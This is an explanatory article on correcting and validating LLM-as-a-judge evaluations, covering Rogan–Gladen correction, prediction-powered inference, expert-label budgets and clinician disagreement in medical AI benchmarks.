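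The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out because of the share of AIVA's answers that happened to be acceptable. If 95% were acceptable, the same judge would score AIVA at only about 90%, because it would have many good answers to reject by mistake and few bad ones to pass. If only 40% were acceptable, the judge would score AIVA at 44%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overrates tools below a certain score and underrates tools above it. For the Mayo judge, that score is about 64%.

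Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one.

### Two tools in the wrong order

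Judge errors do the most damage when they differ between tools. Suppose tool A is right 60% of the time and tool B 50%, but B's wrong answers are more fluent, so the judge accepts more of them as correct.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable answers | 60% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Acceptable answers passed, as a share of all answers | 54% | 45% |
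| Unacceptable answers passed, as a share of all answers | 12% | 25% |
| Raw score | 66% | 70% |

A buyer who relied on the raw scores would choose the worse tool. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true figures: (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60% for A and (0.70 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 50% for B. But this works only if the evaluator measured the judge's error rates separately for each tool. With A's error rates, B's corrected score would be 67%, so B would still look better. Averaging the judge's error rates across the two tools wouldn't help either, because applying the same correction to both still ranks the tool with the higher raw score first.

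In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ranked the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama 3 70B is 79% accurate on the test, and the resulting ranking was badly scrambled. The paper also proves that the order can reverse completely. This happens, for example, when several tools answer yes-or-no questions and each gets right everything the judge gets right. The tools can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where every correct answer is marked wrong, so the best tool gets the lowest score.

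High overall agreement does little to prevent a judge from ranking tools in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with the experts on a share r of answers, its score for a tool can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, so in the worst case it can rank two tools reliably only if they differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). The Mayo judge agreed with the physicians on 93.4% of accept-or-reject verdicts, so it could reverse the order of two tools up to 13 points apart. Most judges won't produce the worst case, but a buyer can't rule it out from the agreement figure alone.

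### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's net error directly. The judge scores a large number of the tool's answers. Experts label a small random sample of further answers, and the judge scores those too. The evaluator then works out how far the judge's scores were from the experts' labels on the small sample, and adds that difference to the judge's average on the large one:

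estimate = average judge score on the large sample + average of (expert label − judge score) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers from tool B. On another 200 answers, experts accept 98 and the judge passes 138. The judge passes 40 more than the experts, a difference of 20 percentage points, so the estimated expert acceptance rate is 70% − 20% = 50%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends on the judge. With thousands of judge scores, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between judge and expert in the small sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of these differences as the share of answers on which the two disagree, minus the square of the judge's net error. For tool A, that is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.176. The experts' labels on their own have a variance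 of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so using the judge makes the estimate more precise. For tool B, the differences have a variance of 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26 and the labels 0.25, so the expert labels alone would give a slightly more precise estimate.

A later version of the method, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0, the estimate is just the experts' average, and with a weight of 1, it is the formula above. If e is the expert's label, j the judge's score and n the number of expert labels, then with unlimited judge scores the variance of the estimate is

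[Var(e) − 2λ × Cov(e, j) + λ² × Var(j)] / n

With unlimited judge scores, the variance of the combined estimate is smallest when the weight on the judge's scores is λ = Cov(e, j) / Var(j), where e is the expert's label and j is the judge's score. The variance is then Var(e) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between judge and expert, compared with Var(e) / n for the expert labels alone. So n expert labels plus any number of judge scores are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method can beat this limit for pass-or-fail verdicts, given the same random samples and no model of how the judge's errors depend on the question.

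The limit depends on ρ rather than on the agreement rate, and the two can differ widely. The table shows the limit for the two invented tools, the Mayo judge, and the earlier invented safety check that passed seven of ten unsafe answers.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | ρ² | Most that 200 expert labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented safety check | 91% | 0.15 | 234 |
| On tool B | 70% | 0.19 | 247 |
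| On tool A | 82% | 0.39 | 325 |
| Mayo Clinic's judge | 93% | 0.70 | 670 |

The safety check agrees with the experts almost as often as the Mayo judge does, but it adds very little to their labels.

### Why a weaker judge can't do more than double the labels

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the tool it grades, which is the situation developers of the best tools are in. The gain is then at most 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, so 200 expert labels combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 400 expert labels alone, however many answers the judge scores.

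The tool's accuracy here is the share of its answers that are truly acceptable, and the judge's accuracy is the share of its pass-or-fail verdicts that match the experts'. The theorem assumes that the judge's accuracy is at least 50% and no higher than the tool's, that the experts label a random sample, and that the correction method is unbiased.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, all the mistakes are false alarms. The judge then flags all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so half its flags are wrong, and 200 expert labels combined with its scores are as informative as 360 labels alone. If half the mistakes are false alarms and half are missed bad answers, the 200 labels with the judge's scores are as informative as about 250. If all the mistakes are missed bad answers, the judge passes every answer and its scores add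 no information. As tools improve, bad answers become rarer, so a judge must make very few mistakes for its flags to be informative.

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the tool. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many, each expert label could be worth up to four labels, and if it makes a quarter as many, up to eight. For example, the Mayo judge made 85 mistakes while AIVA gave 357 incorrect answers, presumably because the guidance and decision rules in the judge's prompt made grading an answer easier than writing one. A narrow task, a written criterion, a reference answer or training the judge specifically for the task can help in the same way.

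But this advantage shrinks as the tool improves. If AIVA reached 95% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the judge would be slightly less accurate than the tool. The theorem would then apply, and 200 expert labels would be worth about 330 instead of 670. (A tool that good also needs fewer labels for the same precision, so the hospital would not necessarily have to pay for more.)

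In practice, the gains are often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU and the 2023 chat benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. In one comparison, this raised the gain slightly above two for a tool whose accuracy was five points below the judge's. Earlier studies that used prediction-powered inference for model evaluation rarely found gains above 50%. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer judges usually grade newer tools, and the limit depends on whether the judge or the tool is more accurate.

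Newer judges can still be weak at predicting people's preferences. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences on 68.34% of chatbot comparisons. If its errors were evenly balanced between the two sides, ρ² would be about 0.13, and adding its scores to 200 human labels would give at most the precision of about 230 human labels.

### How many expert labels an evaluation needs

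The simplest way to plan an evaluation is to start from the number of expert labels it would need without a judge. For a tool that answers correctly about two-thirds of the time, experts need to label about 340 answers to get a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. A judge can reduce this to 340 × (1 − ρ²) at best, which is about 200 labels if ρ² is 0.4 and about 100 if it is 0.7.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many answers the judge must score to get near that minimum number of expert labels. With a judge whose ρ² is 0.7, an evaluator who wants the precision of 200 expert labels needs 65 if the judge scores 2,000 answers and about 92 if it scores 400. The minimum is 60, so having the judge score another 10,000 answers would save at most five more expert labels. The plan also depends on an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. If that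 estimate is too high, the evaluator will collect too few labels and won't find out until the confidence interval turns out too wide.

The Rogan–Gladen correction often needs more labels because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a raw score of 30%, and about 200 labels bring the interval's width below 10 points. But this judge would also give 30% to a tool with no acceptable answers, so the interval is cut off at zero and looks unusually narrow. If the same judge gave a raw score of 70%, two-thirds of the tool's answers would be acceptable, and their formula would require about 540 labels, compared with only 340 if experts worked without the judge.

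Lee and colleagues ask when a corrected judge beats the same number of expert labels used alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for a tool that is right half the time, and about 93% for one that is right 90% of the time. None of the seven judges tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

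A corrected score can also be unbiased but too imprecise to use. In another test on Chatbot Arena, the correction removed nearly all the bias from the win rates of six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most competing products.

When labels are very scarce, it can be worth accepting a little bias to get a steadier estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the tool's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the expert labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that also sorted the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared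 with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels, but they are too modest to make up for having far too few.

### A rule of thumb for when a judge is worth using

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to estimate how good a judge must be to be worth using. It recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where adding the judge's scores made a set of expert labels as informative as a set about one and a half times the size. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify using the judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The best judge in the study of German medical questions, with a kappa of 0.694, would meet the recommended threshold. The judges in the Rwandan study averaged 0.22 on rating scales and probably would not meet it. Of the invented tools, A falls just short of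 0.4 and B just short of 0.2.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each tool or version being compared, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Those numbers are enough for the statistical methods to work properly, but they don't guarantee a narrow interval. Thirty labels would still leave a margin of error of about 9 points either way, given a judge as good as Mayo's and a tool as good as AIVA.

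A judge that passes the 0.4 threshold still needs the correction. When Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups of equal quality, tests on the judge's raw scores often showed a difference that didn't exist. With scores on a scale, this happened most when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers would call almost perfect. The likely reason is that random noise hides a small bias. If a judge is consistent and slightly biased toward one group, its scores will show a "significant" difference every time, given enough answers. Yes-or-no verdicts were safer, but at a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of the tests still gave a false positive, when only 5% should have.

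Arawjo illustrates the opposite mistake with invented data, in which a student adds plain-writing rules to a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The rules make the feedback shorter, but the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's raw scores agree closely with the student's own ratings (intraclass correlation 0.83), yet they show almost no difference between the versions (−0.08 points out of 25). After a correction based on 15 labels per version, the plain version is ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The student didn't need to know about the judge's length bias, because the labels measured its effect directly.

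### Sending more of the hard cases to experts

In a two-stage design, the judge scores every answer, and experts then label a sample drawn more heavily from the answers on which the judge is unreliable. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which agreement between models and experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. With a range that wide, checking all 21 equally often would be wasteful.

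To keep the estimate unbiased, the evaluator has to weight each expert label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If experts see one in eight of the hard items and one in fifteen of the easy ones, each correction on a hard item counts eight times and each on an easy item fifteen times. This works because the evaluator sets those chances and so knows them exactly.

Kim gives an example with 500 items on which the judge is good (a ρ² of 0.8) and 500 on which it is poor (0.3). To match the precision of 200 expert labels, the evaluator needs 33 labels on the first group and 61 on the second, 94 in total. A careless split, with 150 labels on the first group and 45 on the second, would take 195 for the same precision. But sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the 94-label split saves only about seven. In Kim's calculations, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge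 was very good on one group and nearly useless on the other, but was barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

The design is more useful for guarding against the judge's errors than for saving expert effort, provided that every item has some chance of review. If a hospital sent physicians only the answers that the judge flagged, the physicians would remove the false alarms but never see the dangerous answers that the judge had passed, and the hospital could not estimate how many there were.

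### Limiting the risk of approving a bad tool

A hospital deciding whether to approve a tool needs to know that its failure rate is below some limit, but may not need its exact score. The hospital also wants the risk of wrongly approving a tool to be small, say 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's flags to test whether the failure rate is below the limit while controlling that risk.

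Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 10%, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. For a tool exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of answers. If the hospital knew the judge's error rates exactly and had 10,000 judged answers, it could approve any tool with fewer than about 12.9% of its answers flagged, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 9.3%.

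In reality, the hospital has to estimate the error rates from expert labels, so the test lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. With 200 labels, 20 of them on bad answers, the threshold drops to about 10.8%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.8%. A test using only the 200 expert labels would approve a tool with an observed failure rate of up to 6.5%. Adding 10,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge would therefore barely help a good tool get approved. Most of the loss comes from uncertainty about how often the judge flags good answers. Because good answers are common, a small error in that rate changes the total a lot.

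Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which the judge helps, and confirm them on public datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. Tests based on prediction-powered inference were usually more likely than their method to approve a good tool. But their method shows the judge's error rates, so a developer can see whether to look for a judge that misses fewer failures or one that raises fewer false alarms. The 5% limit is approximate. It becomes more exact as the samples grow, and is less reliable when failures are so rare that the experts see only a handful.

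### Testing whether a judge could replace an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge is as good as one more human rater. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator sets one of these people aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. Ties count for both. The judge beats that person if it does well enough. The evaluator repeats this for everyone else, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests at once.

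"Well enough" includes an allowance, ε, because the judge is cheaper than an expert. Say the judge does at least as well as an expert on 80 of 100 items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85. If ε is 0.2, the judge's 5-point deficit is clearly within the allowance, so the judge counts as beating this expert. If ε is 0.1, the deficit is still within the allowance, but 100 items are too few to rule out a true deficit larger than the allowance, so the judge doesn't count as beating the expert. The choice of ε can decide the result, so an evaluator should fix it before seeing the data.

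On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, at least one of the six models they tried passed. This measures how often someone who tries several models and prompts will find a suitable judge, which is a lower bar than a given judge passing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports the more useful figure, how often a given judge passes, for a successor to the test. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompting techniques for each judge, though some of that improvement may be luck.

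The new test repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. It no longer requires the same people to label every item, a condition that 11 of the 20 datasets didn't meet. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people agree with each other at 0.2 or more on a chance-corrected scale, because below that there is little shared opinion for the judge to match.

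Neither version corrects a tool's score. A judge could pass and still favor one tool over another, as an individual expert might. Collecting thousands of verdicts from that one judge wouldn't average out the bias. A hospital that has shown its judge to be as good as another physician still needs expert labels on each tool's answers to compare the tools fairly.

### What the corrections depend on

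All of these methods need expert labels on a representative sample of the tool's current answers. The safest way to get such a sample is to draw it at random. A set that a hospital collected for another purpose, such as training staff to spot errors, may contain far more failures than everyday use does.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a labeled set whose share of acceptable answers differs from the share in current use. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 25% of the labeled answers are acceptable, compared with 50% of current answers. The judge passes 45% of the labeled set, which is 20 points too many, and 60% of current answers. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 20 points and estimates 40%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%. This works only if the judge detects bad answers equally well in both sets,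 and a collection of memorable failures is probably easier to judge than the subtle ones in everyday use.

Using earlier results to choose which answers to label next can also invalidate the statistics. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the sampling doesn't depend on preferences already observed, though newer versions allow this dependence.

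The labels used for the correction must also be separate from any used to improve the judge. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on 100 labeled answers, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those 100 than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. According to Arawjo, even an informal tweak after glancing at where the judge and the experts disagree counts as using the labels to improve the judge.

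A judge's error rates depend on the tool it is judging, as the example of tools A and B shows, so each tool needs its own expert labels. Agreement among judges can't replace those labels. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two judges small enough to run locally agreed with two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. The paper presents the comparison only as a way to choose which judges to test against experts, and no dental hygiene expert had yet graded the coach's responses.

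A new version of the tool, a different judge model or a reworded prompt can change the error rates, so each requires new labels. At the Rwandan study's price of $9.17 per clinician rating, 30 labels would cost about $275. That many labels is enough to notice if a tool has suddenly become much worse, but detecting a decline of two or three points would take hundreds.

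## What an expert's label is worth when experts disagree

Statistical corrections adjust a judge's average to match the experts' verdicts, even when the experts are wrong. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a perfect judge flags all 20. If the experts notice only 8, the judge appears to have raised 12 false alarms, and prediction-powered inference will raise the tool's score from the correct 80% to 92%. More labels from the same experts would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

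### How much clinicians disagree about AI advice

Yesil (October 2026) reported in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* that even expert clinicians struggle to agree on whether AI health advice is acceptable. The study behind the report, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring. In it, 15 clinicians rated 250 items, including chatbots' replies to health questions on Reddit, AI-made health videos and letters between doctors. They rated each item on ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

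Two clinicians gave the same rating only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the kind of item. When the researchers merged "agree" with "strongly agree", and did the same for the negative ratings, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how strongly positive or negative a rating should be.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about whether a criterion applied at all, because "not applicable" counted as a separate answer. When clinicians rated the references in the doctors' letters, they chose "not applicable" more than half the time. Two oncologists who were both happy with a letter would count as disagreeing if one approved of its references and the other thought it didn't need any. Still, for the kind of item with the least agreement, about 40% of paired ratings differed even on the merged scale.

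### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreements result from slips. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, list slips, bias and differences in judgment among the reasons why even highly experienced clinicians label the same case differently. Annotators are especially likely to miss an error in a long, mostly correct text. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and wrote some of the prompts to induce a factual error. In 35 passages where they expected an error, neither the human annotators nor GPT-5 reported one, although the chatbot may sometimes have resisted the prompt and made no error.

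Experts also handle missing information differently. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests the safety of AI advice for molecular tumor boards, the meetings at which specialists match cancer treatments to a tumor's genetics. Two oncologists labeled 50 of its cases. One matched the benchmark's label on all 50, and the other matched it on 34 (kappa 0.55). Seven of the 16 disagreements concerned missing clinical information, and in those the first oncologist kept to the benchmark's strict definitions.

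The right answer can depend on where and when a physician practices. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives the example of converting a methadone dose into an equivalent dose of morphine. A 2016 US federal guideline set the conversion factor at 12 for doses above 60 mg a day. Its 2022 replacement lowered the factor to 4.7, but some states' guidelines still reflect the older figure. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day thus converts to either 960 mg or 376 mg of morphine, depending on the guideline. Many questions in the same benchmark also ask for a clinical score without specifying whether to calculate it at admission, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge.

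Vague criteria also cause disagreement, but apparently only a little. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed more often on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones, but this difference and the length of the texts together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how strictly physicians graded also mattered little. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

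Other questions have several defensible answers, however much the experts know. Two oncologists may disagree about whether a few extra months of life are worth severe side effects. Yet Borgohain and Mariathas found that genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement, whereas missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of it. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. Evaluators can prevent some disagreements by adding the missing facts to the case, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

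### How several opinions become one label

The simplest reference standard is one expert's verdict, but it hides any disagreement between experts. If *OpenMTB-Audit* had used only one oncologist to check its labels, their measured accuracy would have been 100% with the first oncologist and 68% with the second.

A majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The vote doesn't help when the experts all miss the same error, and the final label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. In the chatbot answers that Cecil and Freedman collected, at least two annotators read each of 1,741 passages containing factual claims. They disagreed about 402 passages and agreed that there was an error in only six. Medical experts later reviewed 834 suspicious passages from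 the whole collection and found errors in about 84% of them. An accurate judge tested against the annotators' labels alone would have appeared to raise hundreds of false alarms.

In adjudication, a further expert settles the cases on which the others disagree. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used this method to test an AI system on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two annotators answered each question, and a senior hematologist decided when their answers differed or only one of them had answered. Nobody reviewed the answers on which the two agreed, so a mistake they shared would have become part of the reference standard. The researchers had no answer to compare with the system's if both annotators declined a question, or if the hematologist declined too. They dropped those questions, but a hospital's tool would still get them.

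An adjudicator's decision is also one person's opinion, and another adjudicator may disagree. Cecil and Freedman had two adjudicators review some of the passages. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of them, and pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed on 67% of a different set.

Experts who discuss their disagreements can correct a misreading that a vote would count, but some may give way without being persuaded. The panel that developed the OMNI rubric moved on when nobody objected, and Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that silence or deference may have passed for agreement. Discussion may also produce a standard that only the participants share. In the *TASTE* study, researchers who discussed proposals in pairs did not come to agree more with colleagues outside the pair. If evaluators publish the individual verdicts along with the final label, readers can check for at least some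 of these problems.

### People who stand in for the right expert

Many "expert" labels come from people who are not specialists in the subject. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, five doctors judged whether the writers of 300 intensive-care notes thought the patient was improving. The researchers found clinicians very hard to recruit because of their workload. The five were one intensive-care consultant, one respiratory consultant and three registrars (doctors still in specialist training). Registrars probably read such notes well, since they write many of them, but they might be less suited to judging whether the treatment was right.

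The annotators in *Beyond Majority Vote* were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgments. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha. On the passages that went to adjudication, a typical annotator agreed with the medical experts 27% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5. This comparison favors GPT-5, because nearly half of those passages were sent to adjudication because it had flagged an error that the annotators had not. Even with this advantage, GPT-5 missed 173 of the roughly 700 errors that the medical experts found.

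Cecil and Freedman recruited both groups of adjudicators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and relied on its certification of their skills. The fact-checkers, who compared each passage with published sources, agreed with the medical experts on 73% of passages. The experts alone saw an error in 18%, and the fact-checkers alone in 9%. Some of the errors that only the experts reported may take clinical training to notice, and others may reflect personal opinions that no source supports.

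A hospital can test people who label items in place of a specialist the same way it would test a model judge, by having the right specialist label a random sample of the same items. If students replace the specialist and a model then replaces the students, high agreement between the model and the students shows only that the model grades like a student.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

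Most evaluations make experts choose one verdict even when they think several are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that an item has more than one reasonable verdict, and show that it can lead an evaluator to select the wrong model as the judge.

Suppose a hospital wants to hold back any chatbot reply that a physician could reasonably consider unsafe. Of 100 replies, 60 are clearly safe, 10 are clearly unsafe, and 30 could be either, depending, for example, on whether the patient lives alone. If the physicians have to give each reply a single verdict, they call those 30 safe.

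| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly safe replies | Safe | Safe |
| 10 clearly unsafe replies | Unsafe | 7 unsafe, 3 safe |
| 30 debatable replies, one verdict allowed | Unsafe | Safe |
| 30 debatable replies, several verdicts allowed | Safe or unsafe | Safe |
| Agreement with physicians, one verdict allowed | 70% | 97% |
| Correct decisions to release or hold back | 100% | 67% |

Judge B scores higher than Judge A on the usual agreement test but performs much worse on the hospital's task. Judge A identifies the same two possibilities as the physicians but chooses differently between them when it has to give a single answer.

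Adding more physicians wouldn't solve this problem, because their answers would lack the same information. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single verdicts don't reveal which other verdicts the raters would have accepted, unless the instructions cover every case where more than one verdict is reasonable. An evaluator can therefore add a "maybe" option and define it as "both verdicts are reasonable". Otherwise, the raters and each candidate judge can mark every verdict they consider reasonable. The evaluator then compares how often the raters and each judge included each verdict on each item, and picks the judge with the smallest average squared difference.

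In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, standard methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with this approach. Experts don't have to relabel everything. In an earlier version of the experiments, with eight models, collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items was enough to convert the remaining single verdicts and do almost as well. The best standard measure, which compares the full spread of raters' verdicts with the judge's, was also nearly as good as long as fewer than about 20–30% of the raters who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one.

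The existing datasets recorded only the single verdict each person gave on an item, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated how many other verdicts people might have accepted, varying the number across the range they had measured in the models. The tasks involved judging qualities such as toxicity and fluency, not professional work. The logic should carry over to a physician's safety rating, but these experiments can't be used to estimate how much a hospital would gain.

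### The highest correlation a perfect judge can reach

Unreliable experts make every judge look worse. Suppose half of the variation in one expert's scores reflects the quality of the work and half is individual error. This expert's reliability is 0.5. A judge that measured quality perfectly could explain only the half that reflects quality, and a correlation is the square root of the share of variation explained. The judge would therefore correlate with this expert at √0.5, or about 0.71. The general formula for this effect, called attenuation, is

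correlation of judge with expert = correlation of judge with quality × √(expert's reliability)

"Quality" here means the average score that a very large group of similar experts would give. The formula assumes that the expert's individual errors are unrelated to the judge's.

In HealthBench, physicians passed 77% of answers, and two physicians judging the same answer disagreed about 22% of the time. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement is about 1 − 0.22/0.35, or 0.38. Because the verdicts are yes-or-no, this figure can serve as a rough estimate of one physician's reliability.

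| Reliability of one expert | Perfect judge's correlation with one expert | Perfect judge's correlation with the average of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (roughly HealthBench) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

To reach 0.62, the judge would have to estimate the share of physicians who would pass each answer, since a yes-or-no verdict would score lower.

An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how well a judge correlates with the experts' shared opinion. If the judge correlates with one expert at 0.6, and that expert's reliability is 0.5, its correlation with the shared opinion is about 0.6 / √0.5 = 0.85. This requires at least two experts' scores on the same items, because the evaluator can't estimate reliability from one set of scores. If the evaluator underestimates the reliability, the corrected correlation will be too high.

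### Whether beating expert–expert agreement makes a judge as good as an expert

The case for calling such a judge "as good as an expert" is that it has less random error than a single expert. With a reliability of 0.5, two experts correlate with each other at 0.5, and each correlates with their shared opinion at 0.71. A judge that correlates with that shared opinion at 0.85 would track it better than a typical expert does. This is an advantage if the goal is to reproduce the profession's usual opinion.

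But the comparison is fair only if the jury and the clinicians are measured against the same standard. MedHELM reports agreement of 0.47 between its jury and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians. If both figures are correlations, a single clinician's ratings correlate with the clinicians' shared opinion at √0.43, or 0.66. If the 0.47 came from comparing the jury with one clinician at a time, the jury's correlation with the shared opinion is 0.72, better than a clinician's. If it came from comparing the jury with the average of two clinicians, the jury's correlation is only 0.61, worse than a clinician's.

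Even when the comparison is fair, the judge may have learned biases that the experts share. Suppose a quarter of the variation in experts' scores reflects real quality, a quarter reflects a shared habit, such as trusting confident prose, and half is individual error. Their reliability is still 0.5, because the shared habit makes their scores agree just as real quality does.

| What the judge measures | Correlation with one expert |
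|---|---|
| Quality and the shared habit | 0.71 |
| Quality alone | 0.50 |
| The shared habit alone | 0.50 |

A judge that ignores the experts' bias gets the same score as one that measures only that bias, and a judge that copies the experts, including their bias, scores highest. Adding more experts of the same kind wouldn't change this ranking.

Easy answers can also hide a judge's weakness. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are easy and each expert mislabels 5% of those. Two experts then agree on about 90% of the easy answers, and they agree on 70% of the 20 hard ones. The judge labels every easy answer correctly, so it matches an expert on 95% of them, but it matches an expert on only 60% of the hard ones. Overall, the judge agrees with an expert 88% of the time, and two experts agree 86% of the time. The judge looks better than an expert, although it is worse on the hard cases, where a hospital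 most needs an expert.

Real work includes both cases on which experts mostly agree and cases on which they often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' concordance was 75% overall but 48% for borderline abnormal cells. In their own data, physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Part of this pattern is circular because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by how many physicians passed it, but a weaker effect remained when they allowed for this.

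If a model judge outperforms individual experts on hard items under the same conditions, it can reasonably replace an additional opinion from that group, but not the opinion of an expert with different training who might notice what the group misses.

### Judging work as good as the expert's own

An expert's answers become a worse reference standard as the tool being tested becomes more capable. Suppose an expert gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A tool gets 95 right, and its five mistakes are on questions the expert got right. Marked against the expert's answers, the tool scores 85%, while a weaker tool that matched the expert on every question, including the ten the expert got wrong, would score 100%.

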